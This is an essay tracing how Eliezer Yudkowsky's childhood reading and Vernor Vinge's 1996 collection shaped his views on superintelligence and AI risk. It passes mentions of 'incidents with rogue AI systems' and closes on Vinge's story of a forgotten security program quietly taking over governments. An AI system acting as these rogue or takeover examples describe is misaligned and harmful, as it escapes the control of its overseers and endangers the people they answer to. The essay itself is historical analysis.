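# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early reading and writings as evidence of what fiction contributed to concern about AI risk

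## Who Yudkowsky is, what is in dispute and what counts as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 11 September 1979 in Chicago) is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, best known for arguing that machines much smarter than people would by default cause human extinction. He grew up in a Modern Orthodox Jewish family, left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, and taught himself instead of attending high school or university. Yudkowsky writes on his home page that his parents were "early adopters" and that he has been online "since a rather young age".

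Yudkowsky was online so young that a public record survives of what he believed at seventeen. In 1996 he set out to bring about, as fast as possible, a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. About seven years later he was the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would be disastrous by default. He was also an avid reader of science fiction, and a collection by the novelist Vernor Vinge helped to set his aim in 1996. Critics often say that fear of AI comes from science fiction, and the record of his early beliefs makes it possible to check that claim in his case, at least roughly.

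Yudkowsky's present position is nearly the opposite of his 1996 plan. He is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that he co-founded. MIRI now calls for a stop to all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are good for humanity. It reached this position in stages. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the problem or even try very hard. In January 2024 MIRI (2024) told supporters in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably come before research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone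 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Yudkowsky allowed that sounding alarmist might put some people off, but told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening".

MIRI staff have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a congressman had held the book up in the chambers of Congress that January. By the autumn of 2026, MIRI was telling its readers that the global conversation on AI had begun. This followed a researcher's public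 resignation from the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from company heads and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

### The lists and the institute

Most of what Yudkowsky wrote before 2001 was posted to the Extropians email list or grew out of it. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the group as techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians who were active online in the 1990s. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Members included Eric Drexler, who proposed machines that build objects atom by atom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The list's original archive survives, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from Mars and cryonics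 to morality and AI.

Yudkowsky wrote on that list from 1996 and grew impatient with it. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) introduced a breakaway list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, Vinge's word for the point at which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to us. He wrote that the parent list had drawn complaints about too little talk of what to do now, a lack of people with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list was to be a place fit for "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". At nineteen, then, he counted science-fiction authors among the people worth recruiting, which shows that he rated them highly but not that he took his beliefs from them.

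The SL4 list followed in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised for future shock. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky explained that a person's level was meant to measure what they could consider calmly. Somebody at level two, for example, thinks about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He conceded that nearly everyone used the scale for what fascinated them instead. SL4 was stricter than its parent list. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that it was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, and that advanced topics were preferred to basics. Even so, SL4's chat page mentions a considerable overlap with the people in the Extropians' room.

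Yudkowsky met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the Extropians list, and on 22 July 2000 they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta. The date comes from *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopedia article about the institute that a blog copied in November 2005. Yudkowsky already had a technical programme. Around May 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published his notice of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a long paper on building a "seed" AI, a program that could improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own source code. The Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI names Sabine Atkins as a third founder.

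### Four things fiction might have done

The suspicion that fear of AI is borrowed from fiction is easy to voice but seldom spelled out. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk against the alarm, remarks that "The computer that takes over the world is a staple scifi trope" before turning to the premises of the argument for AI risk. The remark is true, but it doesn't show that anyone took their opinions from the trope. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) uses "stories" as a reproach. It also claims that the AI safety community has no standard argument, only a central figure, Yudkowsky, which makes his biography matter more. MIRI's history of itself, by contrast, says that Yudkowsky "realized" between 2000 and 2003 that there would be a problem in aligning AI with human values, which presents his concern as a discovery he made by thinking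 about the matter.

Both versions could be partly right, because "it came from science fiction" covers at least four different claims.

The simplest account is that fiction was the source of the idea. Yudkowsky would have met the thought that machines might outgrow and destroy people in a story, and carried it into his essays. If so, the danger should appear early in his writing, soon after the reading, and in the form stories usually give it, with robots that resent their makers or a computer that wants to rule. It should also appear before he had met the same thought in nonfiction. That is hard to establish, because the statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in which a machine able to design better machines sets off rapid self-improvement, and a curious teenager could have learned of this from fiction or nonfiction. Nor is every mention of Vinge in the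 archive evidence of fiction's influence. He wrote novels, but Yudkowsky's essay *Singularity Analysis* answers him as one contributor to a colloquium on the Singularity, alongside Hanson, Bostrom and the Extropian philosopher Max More. The idea that superintelligence is possible may also have a different origin from the idea that it is dangerous.

Fiction may instead have supplied the motive. Many people accept in the abstract that machines may one day outthink them but do nothing about it. A novel can make the prospect feel like the most important thing in the world. Evidence for this would be a particular book tied to a particular decision, accompanied by strong feeling, with the stated reasons for the decision coming from elsewhere. However, the same excitement can drive a person to hasten superintelligence or to try to stop it, so proof that a story moved Yudkowsky in 1996 would explain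 why he cared about the subject in 2003 but not why he feared it by then.

Vocabulary is the easiest influence to spot, and usually the least important. Yudkowsky called future superintelligences "Powers", after the godlike beings in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. One test is to replace the borrowed word with a plain description and see whether the argument still holds. If it does, fiction contributed a label, and the label should fade in later years while the conclusions stay the same. This test should be used with some caution, because a word like "Power" can also imply that a superintelligence is single or impossible to resist, and a writer who thinks in that word may never defend those assumptions.

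The last possibility is bias in judging how likely an outcome is. People tend to rate as probable what they can easily picture, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and novels make some futures very easy to picture. This is the most serious form of the charge and the hardest to test, because a biased writer sincerely offers arguments and doesn't cite the novel that made him readier to accept them. The signs would be indirect: confidence well beyond the reasons given, forecasts structured like plots, and conclusions he keeps after their supporting arguments have failed. The bias could also produce too much optimism. A boy raised on stories of brilliant inventors might overrate the chance that a brilliant inventor will save everybody, and Yudkowsky's first plan fits that description at least as well as his later warnings fit the robot revolt.

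Only bias is a direct reason to distrust his judgement. An idea may be correct even if someone first met it in fiction or came to care about it because of fiction.

### Dated record and recollection

The evidence consists of dated mailing-list messages and essays that Yudkowsky wrote close to the events, and of later recollections. The most important recollections are in a series of autobiographical posts that he published in September and October 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning.

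Yudkowsky's dated early writings are useful evidence because he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out, so a message from 1998 cannot have been adjusted to suit the opinions of 2008. But he was very young and was writing for an audience that prized audacity. In 1999 he wrote that the Extropians list, at its best, was a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", and his own writing was often similarly bold. *The Plan to Singularity*, his plan for reaching the Singularity, begins by calling itself the first attempt at a complete path and adds that "it has no competition". He goes on, "I intend to spend my life making it real." It is difficult to judge from the text how much of this is conviction and how much is recruitment. A reader looking for signs that he thought of events as a story will find them here whether or not any novel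 put them there, because ordinary teenage grandiosity would look much the same.

Yudkowsky revised his essays in place, so a sentence in a surviving copy may be newer than the date on the essay. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* to 18 November 1996, but the text it links to is version 1.2.5. *The Plan to Singularity* carries a later note that the founding of the institute had made much of it obsolete. Mailing-list messages are safer because emails aren't rewritten after they are sent, but there are so many that a determined reader can find quotes to support almost any account of him. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critic describes going through old papers, blog posts and list discussions and coming away with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's forecasting record. He grants that how he found his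 examples affects how representative they are. If Yudkowsky doesn't mention a novel, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence him, because people seldom cite the novels they read as children.

Yudkowsky's recollections can fill that gap, since only he knows what he read and how it struck him. But they are subject to hindsight, and he wrote the 2008 posts to teach a lesson. They use his younger self, whom he calls "Eliezer1997", to show how an intelligent person goes wrong. The posts are unflattering, which counts in their favour, but a writer teaching a lesson has reason to make the mistake neater and his realisation of it sharper than they were.

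The institute's accounts of its own beginnings show how quickly people tidy up their memories. According to MIRI's history page, the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) leaves out the period of acceleration and describes the main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building such AIs "without catastrophic outcomes". The tidying had begun by 2005, when the encyclopedia article described the founders as discussing "the great risk and opportunity" of such intelligence before they set up the institute. Nobody need have lied, since a short summary written for supporters tends to emphasise whatever led up to the present. Yudkowsky's summaries of his own youth may be skewed in the same way.

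So where a recollection and a message from the time agree, the point is fairly secure. Where they differ about what he believed, the message deserves more weight, and where they differ about what he felt or had been reading, the question may have to stay open. The main dates, most of them from Rice's timeline and the 2005 article, are these:

| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1996 | *Staring into the Singularity*, first version |
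| 1998 | *Singularity Analysis* |
| 4 April 1999 | *LIST: Singularitarians* |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on the SL4 list |
| May 2000 | *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* |
| By July 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* |
| 22 July 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute |
| 18 May 2001 | *General Intelligence and Seed AI* |
| 15 June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 7 April 2002 | *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* |
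| May 2004 | *Collective Volition* |
| 14 July 2004 | AsimovLaws.com |
| November 2006 | Start of *Overcoming Bias* |
| September and October 2008 | Autobiographical posts, among them *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* |
| November and December 2008 | Debate with Robin Hanson on the intelligence explosion |

On his home page, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to share his name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." An older wording of the page called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and the years 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". This is a fair reason not to quote a 1999 essay as his view today, but the essay is still evidence of what he thought in 1999, which is what a causal question needs. The disowned writings include *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length treatment from June 2001 of how to design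 an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. He was therefore already working on the problem before 2002, and anyone who takes the cutoff to mark when he first saw any danger will date his change of mind too late.

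## His childhood reading: Pournelle, Regis, Drexler and Moravec

The books Yudkowsky credits with forming his boyhood view of the future are mostly nonfiction. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a collection of essays on energy and space. He grew up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, in which the journalist Ed Regis profiles scientists with outsized ambitions. He read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which introduced the public to molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's idea of machines that build things atom by atom. *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is a similar book, but it is uncertain whether Yudkowsky had read it by 1996. He also read a great deal of science fiction and fantasy.

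The evidence for this comes partly from messages he wrote between 1996 and 2001 and partly from blog posts he wrote in 2008 and 2009. The earlier evidence also includes recollection, because a 1998 message describes his childhood. But he was recalling events from at most eight years before, and he wrote the message before he changed his mind about AI.

| Book | Kind | What the author argues or tells | His age | Evidence |
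|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pournelle, *A Step Farther Out* (1979) | Essays by a novelist | Technology and the resources of space can end scarcity | Nine | Recollection, 2008 |
| Regis, *Great Mambo Chicken* (1990) | Journalism | Serious scientists are planning immortality, space colonies and artificial minds | Ten at the earliest | Dated message, 1998 |
| Drexler, *Engines of Creation* (1986) | Technological forecast | Molecular machines could bring abundance or destroy all life | Probably by eleven | Dated message, 2001; recollections, 2008 and 2009 |
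| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | Technological forecast | Machines will overtake people, who should welcome them as heirs | Unknown | Only indirect, from 2000 |
| Feynman, *QED* (1985) | Popular physics | How light and matter interact | Nine | Dated message, 2001 |
| Weis and Hickman, the Dragonlance novels | Fantasy | A gifted, bitter wizard seeks the power of a god | Nine | Recollection, 2009 |
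| McCaffrey, *Dragonflight* (1968) | Science fiction | Two dragonriders save their planet | Unknown; his first "grownup" book | Recollection, 2009 |
| E. E. Smith, the Lensman novels | Science fiction | Many species unite against an ancient enemy | Eighteen at the latest | Dated message, 1997 |

### Pournelle and the quarrel over limits

*A Step Farther Out* collects the science columns that Pournelle, a science-fiction novelist, wrote for the magazine *Galaxy*. The book is nonfiction, but it came out of the science-fiction world and shares the hopes of many novels of the period. Pournelle argued that humanity need not live on the resources of one planet. He thought that with enough energy, and with metals mined from the asteroids, everybody could be rich, and that the real danger was giving up on growth.

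Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, ranked Pournelle's book among his major childhood influences. He remembered it as a reply to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, to the Club of Rome, the group behind a 1972 report on the limits to growth, and to people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. The historian McCray (2012) describes other technological enthusiasts, with ties to California, who from the 1970s rejected the idea of limits and proposed space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension instead. The nonfiction Yudkowsky read as a child therefore came largely from one side of the debate over limits.

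He took from that side a theory of history in which scientists and engineers had produced every rise in the standard of living, against opposition from the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth. He described the two sides as "rationality and hope" and "ignorance and despair". A third group, whom he calls "pretenders to Deep Wisdom", posed as moderates and set up solemn committees. He says this made him allergic to anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed the speaker wanted applause or was covertly working towards a ban. His father had encouraged this attitude with a saying that today's system would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry.

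This plausibly explains how a boy could read about dangerous machines and not worry about them for years. If he associated warnings with opponents of vaccination, he would take a warning about AI as evidence only about the person giving it. In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought the historical record favoured the technophiles on most questions, but he criticised his younger self for assuming that doing the opposite of the other side would make him right.

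Yudkowsky writes in the post that the Club of Rome predicted massive famines "only years away". A later commenter objected that the group had written about disasters decades away, in the early twenty-first century, and the commenter is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky, at twenty-nine, was apparently still describing Pournelle's opponents much as Pournelle's side had described them to him when he was nine.

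### Regis, Drexler and a plan made at eleven

The odd title of Regis's book refers to chickens that researchers raised in a centrifuge, under higher than normal gravity, and that grew unusually strong. Most of his subjects wanted to do something comparable for people. Regis visited men who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them, designed space colonies, or planned to dismantle stars for their matter, and he wrote at length about Drexler and Moravec. His tone is amused, but he takes the science seriously.

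In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had grown up in the 1980s and 1990s with a copy of Regis's book. He said he had wanted in those years to build his own planet, have a faster mind without pain, explore the galaxy with "effective immortality" and walk, "uploaded" (with his mind copied into a computer), through his favourite worlds of science fiction and fantasy. These wishes are the best dated evidence of how he combined his reading. Regis could supply the uploading and the immortality as projects real people were working on, while the worlds Yudkowsky wanted to walk through came from novels. He added that his dreams had "a shiny cyberspace finish" but were no more imaginative than those of Vernor Vinge, who had grown up in the 1950s wanting interstellar empires. None of Yudkowsky's wishes concerns danger from machines or anything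 else.

Drexler's book makes a more technical argument. Living cells contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins according to genetic instructions. Drexler proposed that engineers could design a more general device, the assembler, which would bond atoms in almost any stable arrangement by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. An assembler could build computers, repair damaged cells or make another assembler. Since each copy could make further copies, their number would keep doubling.

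Doubling is the source of both the promise and the warning. In the comments on *Raised in Technophilia*, one of Yudkowsky's readers calculated how quickly an assembler that copies itself in six minutes would multiply. Ten doublings an hour give about a thousand machines after one hour, a million after two and a billion after three, so regulators would have little time to react. Drexler's own example was slower, copying itself in about a quarter of an hour, but he calculated that the copies would still outweigh the Earth within two days if they never ran out of material. He did not expect anybody to want this, but he worried that an accident or a weapon might start it. He also saw no practical way to prevent the technology, since any country that banned it would leave the work to others. The remaining option was for responsible people to develop it first and build defences.

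*Engines of Creation* also warns about AI. Drexler expected machines to design other machines far faster than human engineers could, and his chapter on dangers listed both thinking machines and self-copying assemblers as threats to life on Earth. Yudkowsky could therefore have learned from nonfiction, years before 1996, that machine intelligence might be deadly. If he noticed the warning, he didn't act on it. By his own account he first saw, during a debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, that the survival of intelligent life was at stake, and even then he didn't apply the thought to AI. He had the idea available for years without adopting it, so we should be cautious about attributing a person's beliefs to the books on their shelf, including novels.

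Yudkowsky very probably read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* itself before 1996, and not just Regis's pages about Drexler, although no message from before then proves it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another of the autobiographical posts, he recalls that at eleven he expected to spend his life on nanotechnology. He turned eleven in September 1990, the year Regis's book appeared, so either author could have given him the plan. Better evidence comes from September 2001, when a member of the Extropians list asked what to give a very bright ten-year-old to read. Yudkowsky put *Engines of Creation* first among his nonfiction suggestions, so by twenty-one he knew it well enough to recommend it for that age. *Good Idealistic Books are Rare*, a post of 17 February 2009, also includes it among the idealistic nonfiction he remembered from his youth.

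The 2001 list shows what Yudkowsky thought a clever child needed, not what he himself had read at ten. It includes Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal*, which came out in 1994, when he was fourteen. A book's absence is also weak evidence that he hadn't read it, since the list omits Pournelle and Regis, and he certainly grew up with Regis. Besides Drexler, he chose Richard Feynman's *QED* (a favourite of his at nine), Martin Gardner's columns on mathematical games, Douglas Hofstadter's essays and a libertarian tract, *The Incredible Bread Machine*. He told the child to learn a programming language as early as possible, and to borrow David Eddings's fantasy novels from a library, since the child and all his friends would outgrow them within two weeks.

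### Moravec's arithmetic and his welcome to the machines

In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) tried to calculate when computers would match the human brain. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because computer vision researchers had already written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries roughly ten results a second. A program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one result. The retina therefore does the work of a billion instructions a second, which was about the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer in 1989.

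Moravec then scaled up to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second. He estimated that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, so a supercomputer should reach that level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The compromise is the weakest step, because using either of the two original ratios would change the answer by a factor of ten.

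Moravec forecast that machines would overtake people, and the prospect pleased him. He looked forward to a culture free of "its limiting Darwinian roots", in which our descendants would design successors cleverer than themselves. His one regret was that humans might be left behind, staring stupidly at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk, and his remedy was for humans to join the machines. In July 1999, a member of the Extropians list wrote in *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)* that the most memorable thing in *Mind Children* was a procedure for moving a mind out of its brain bit by bit without interrupting consciousness. Moravec found Drexler's future too centred on human beings, because Drexler's immensely clever machines existed only to keep people in luxury.

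A passage in *After Life* touches on the problem Yudkowsky would take up a decade later. Moravec imagined a household robot that learns from internal signals of success and trouble. If an engineer added a module that sent a trouble signal whenever the robot detected distress in somebody nearby, the robot would learn to behave kindly. In this account, an engineer has to build kindness in. Moravec did not go on to ask what would happen if the engineer got it wrong and the robot was cleverer than the engineer.

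In 1998 Yudkowsky was writing about humanity giving birth to something greater, in much the same welcoming spirit as Moravec, but the evidence doesn't show that he absorbed this attitude from Moravec as a boy. In May 2000 somebody on the Extropians list mentioned that Yudkowsky had cited an article by Moravec titled "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction". That August another member found a book that cited *Mind Children* on uploading and then Yudkowsky for a version with tiny robots. Yudkowsky replied that he had now officially been in more than one book, but didn't say whether he had read *Mind Children*. He would in any case have met the outline of Moravec's ideas in Regis.

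A calculation from 1996 suggests that Yudkowsky took at least his numbers from somebody other than Moravec. In *Nanotechnology*, a letter he posted to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, Yudkowsky (1996) said that human history would end in less than thirty years. He put the brain at 10^17 operations a second, 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years at eighteen months each. He added three years for machines to speed up their own development, and named 2025. With Moravec's figure, the same method gives about 2004. Yudkowsky may still have read Moravec and disagreed with him.

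The letter also supports part of the later memoir. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky says that in 1996 he dropped nanotechnology as his life's work because it would only be a tool of greater intelligence. In the letter, written that November, he told the technologist that he had known about the "materialist Utopia aspect" of nanotechnology but had missed the "far more powerful" technologies for enhancing intelligence.

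### What the fiction taught him

Yudkowsky is unusually willing to credit fiction with shaping him. He traces his altruism in *Formative Youth*, a post from early 2009, to the television cartoon *He-Man*, which he watched as a small child and, unlike other children, "failed to compartmentalize". He writes that he can defend wanting to save the world as a sober calculation, but that such a calculation may move him because his first grown-up book was *Dragonflight*, and saving the world is what its two heroes would do. At nine he read the Dragonlance novels and vowed never to end up like Raistlin Majere, their brilliant and embittered wizard. When commenters asked why he had named only fiction, he replied that a real event happens once, while television shows and novels repeat the same message hundreds of times.

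Some commenters doubted it, arguing that altruism is largely inborn and that most people enjoy stories about heroes without becoming reformers. That objection carries some weight against the idea that his altruism came from He-Man, but less against the narrower claim that stories about saving whole worlds led him to look for a problem of that size. The narrower claim is the one relevant to his later career.

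Fiction also made him suspicious of his own ambition. By 1995, according to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he had read enough to know that a stereotypical villain declares a new world order with himself on top. Strains of Ayn Rand and Nietzsche in science fiction annoyed him so much that he went to the other extreme and wrote that "the strong exist to serve the weak". These lessons were about distrusting gifted humans who want power. The wizard Raistlin, from the Dragonlance Legends, is the nearest thing in his known childhood reading to a mind that outgrows all others and ruins the world. In one of the series' futures, Raistlin becomes a god and nothing is left alive, but the moral Yudkowsky drew from him as a boy was about bitterness.

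The third thing Yudkowsky took from his reading was a feeling of kinship with all thinking beings. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he lists "science fiction exalting the siblinghood of sentience" as part of his background. The post's title and motto come from E. E. Smith's *Second Stage Lensmen*, one of a series of space adventures, mostly from the 1930s and 1940s, in which creatures with wildly different bodies serve in one patrol. Evidence from the 1990s supports his account. In October 1997 he made a joke about controlling AIs that only works for readers who know Smith's Lens, a device that lets any two minds communicate, and the following year his email address began with the word "sentience". Somebody who thinks of every mind as a sibling will find it natural to expect goodwill from a superintelligence. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which is on the 2001 list, the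 computer that wakes up becomes the hero's friend. But Smith's novels would equally have supported the opposite expectation, because their ultimate enemy is a race of ancient, immensely powerful minds that want only to dominate.

The lesson with the clearest bearing on risk was unintended. A storytelling convention led Yudkowsky to underestimate a real danger. Pournelle warned repeatedly that the rules change once people leave Earth, and that an astronaut who seals a pressure suit carelessly dies. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky admits that these warnings made little impression, because such deaths happened to minor characters and "the main character didn't usually die halfway through, for some reason". He didn't think himself immortal, and was reluctant even to learn to drive, but he treated humanity's future as immortal. "Lives could be lost, but not the Future", he wrote.

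### His refusal to blame science fiction

In the same post, Yudkowsky asks readers not to blame his errors on Pournelle, his father "or science fiction generally". He says his own personality selected which parts of their teaching he absorbed. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he adds that neither technophilia nor science fiction could have led him astray if he had held himself to a higher standard of rigour.

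Both statements are about fault, and a man can hold himself solely responsible for a mistake that came from his reading. In refusing, he still concedes a good deal about causes. If his personality filtered the teachings of science fiction, then some of them got through, and his remark about rigour implies that a more careful thinker would have resisted the influence.

*Formative Youth* offers a more careful defence. Yudkowsky distinguishes factual beliefs, which an adult "really can recheck and redo", from tastes, ideals and personality, which childhood shapes permanently. He therefore cites fiction for his values and declines to name any factual belief he inherited from childhood. He drew a similar distinction years later in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, telling the journalist John Horgan that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction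 conveys experience. The distinction is reasonable, but he can only recheck the beliefs he has noticed, and his own story about the pressure suit shows fiction influencing a factual one. Novels had tilted his view of how likely humanity is to survive for years before he thought to recheck it.

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that memory is "reconstructed each time we recall" and that he did not trust his own assembly of the old pieces. He also said of his early writings, "Don't ask me to read my old writings; that's too much pain." So at twenty-nine he was judging largely from memory how science fiction had influenced him at nine or sixteen. His testimony is good evidence that he read these books and that they moved him, but much weaker evidence of how far they shaped his estimates, since few people can observe that in themselves even at the time.

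Yudkowsky clears science fiction of blame for errors that were optimistic: his faith in technology, his haste, and his confidence that a superintelligence would be moral. Critics make a different charge, that the genre made him afraid. He was not answering that charge in 2008, and he recalls no story from his reading before 1996 that made him afraid of machines.

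## How a Vinge collection set his aim in 1996

In 1996, probably in the summer, Yudkowsky borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. It is a collection of short fiction by Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In his September 1998 message about the dreams he grew up with, Yudkowsky says the second paragraph of page 47 changed his plans. Vinge writes there that human history will reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation fails and people need new models, and that "the world will pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky first thought "Yes, he's right", and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He was sixteen or had just turned seventeen. A few months later he published *Staring into the Singularity*.

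### A novelist's commentary, not a story

The sentence on page 47 is almost certainly Vinge's own commentary, not part of a story. Vinge wrote a short introduction to each story, according to Author Wars' *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, a catalogue entry for the 1987 paperback. Worlds Without End's *True Names ...and Other Dangers* lists "Bookworm, Run!" first and "True Names" second. Vinge's *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993) gives the length of "Bookworm, Run!" as 14,000 words, which would fill about forty paperback pages. The first story should therefore end, and the introduction to the second begin, around page 47.

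The wording also fits. Leggiere's *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998) reproduces lines from the book in which Vinge explains that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He adds that this happens whenever writers consider "the creation of intelligences greater than our own". The sentence Yudkowsky quotes begins "When this happens", and "this" most obviously refers to the creation of such intelligences. Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) presents nearly the same lines as a remark Vinge made about "Bookworm, Run!" four decades after writing it, so he evidently liked the passage enough to reuse it.

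Vinge had come to the idea by trying to write fiction. In 1962, as a high-school senior, he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", in which scientists at a government laboratory have linked a chimpanzee's mind to a computer. A reviewer for the New England Science Fiction Association describes the chimp as a shy reader who, like Yudkowsky, enjoys E. E. Smith. Out of curiosity, the chimp memorises the secrets of the United States, and he runs away. His keepers catch him, but they realise that the technology made a chimp a match for them. The next step would be to link a human mind to a computer, and Vinge found that he couldn't imagine the result. A reviewer at The Alexandrian thinks the difficulty of telling a story about something incomprehensible shaped the rest of Vinge's career.

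Fiction contributed indirectly. Yudkowsky probably wouldn't have borrowed the book if he hadn't been a reader of science fiction, and Vinge might never have noticed the problem if he hadn't been trying to write a sequel in his head. But Yudkowsky accepted a direct statement about the real future, made in an author's own voice, which he could have read in a magazine and understood without having read any novels. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* from about 1995, Kelly asked Vinge what he meant by a singularity. Vinge answered that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, they will soon make smarter ones, or cause them to be made, and "That's the end of the human era." He called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

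### The memoir of 2008

In his 1998 version of the story, Yudkowsky wrote that "my world was altered", but he played it down when he told it again in *My Childhood Death Spiral* on 15 September 2008. There he wrote that it wasn't "a thunderbolt of revelation" and that he "wasn't that much of a drama queen". He said he didn't jump out of his chair and shout "Eurisko!", a pun on the name of an AI program from around 1980. It was merely "massively obvious in retrospect" that smarter-than-human intelligence would change the future more than any new material could.

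The two accounts mostly agree. In both, he accepts the idea immediately and decides immediately what to do with his life; in 2008 he still writes that he "knew at once". They differ in how much emotion he admits to, and on that point the older message probably deserves more trust. He wrote it only two years after the event, whereas in 2008 he was nearly thirty and had reasons to be embarrassed by his younger self. But the 1998 message is oratory about dreams that die and greater dreams that replace them, and it ends with a future programmer looking out on "the Final Dawn". A conversion scene suits that kind of writing, so he may have exaggerated the emotion. The record doesn't establish whether he felt a jolt that day in 1996 or only a quiet certainty. It is fairly certain that he made the decision quickly, because by November he was publicly telling people to act on it.

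The 2008 account also leaves out the book. Yudkowsky says only that he "encountered the concept of intelligence explosion", without naming Vinge or a library. That phrase comes from a revision for a later book, and the original post very probably had "the Singularity". He used that word for the idea throughout the 1990s, and it was still in the Singularity Institute's name when he wrote the post. On his home page, Yudkowsky says he later abandoned the word because it had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and he introduces the subject with I. J. Good's phrase instead.

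The change matters because Vinge and Good made different claims. Yudkowsky divides the subject into three schools, according to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, held that technology improves exponentially and that one can forecast it by extending the curve. Vinge, a novelist, held that nobody can see past the arrival of smarter minds, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon". Good, a statistician, held that smarter machines would design still smarter ones. A reader of the revised memoir would think that Good's argument converted Yudkowsky in 1996, but by Yudkowsky's own earlier account it was Vinge's remark about the limits of prediction.

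The memoir, unlike the 1998 message, gives a reason why one sentence could have such an effect. By 1995, Yudkowsky recalls, he thought unequal intelligence was the greatest unfairness in human life and a problem to be fixed, "Even if it took my whole life." In a comment under *My Childhood Death Spiral* he agreed that intelligence had been a "terminal value" for him, meaning something he wanted for its own sake. If he remembers this correctly, he already wanted to devote his life to raising intelligence when he read Vinge, who showed him that it might be the most consequential thing anybody could do.

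### Superintelligence in Vinge's stories

Yudkowsky could have learned to fear machines from *True Names and Other Dangers*, the Vinge collection he carried home. In its title novella, published in 1981, hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real identities from the government. A newcomer called the Mailman is quietly taking over governments. He turns out to be a security program that federal researchers built and forgot to switch off, and that has been growing ever since.

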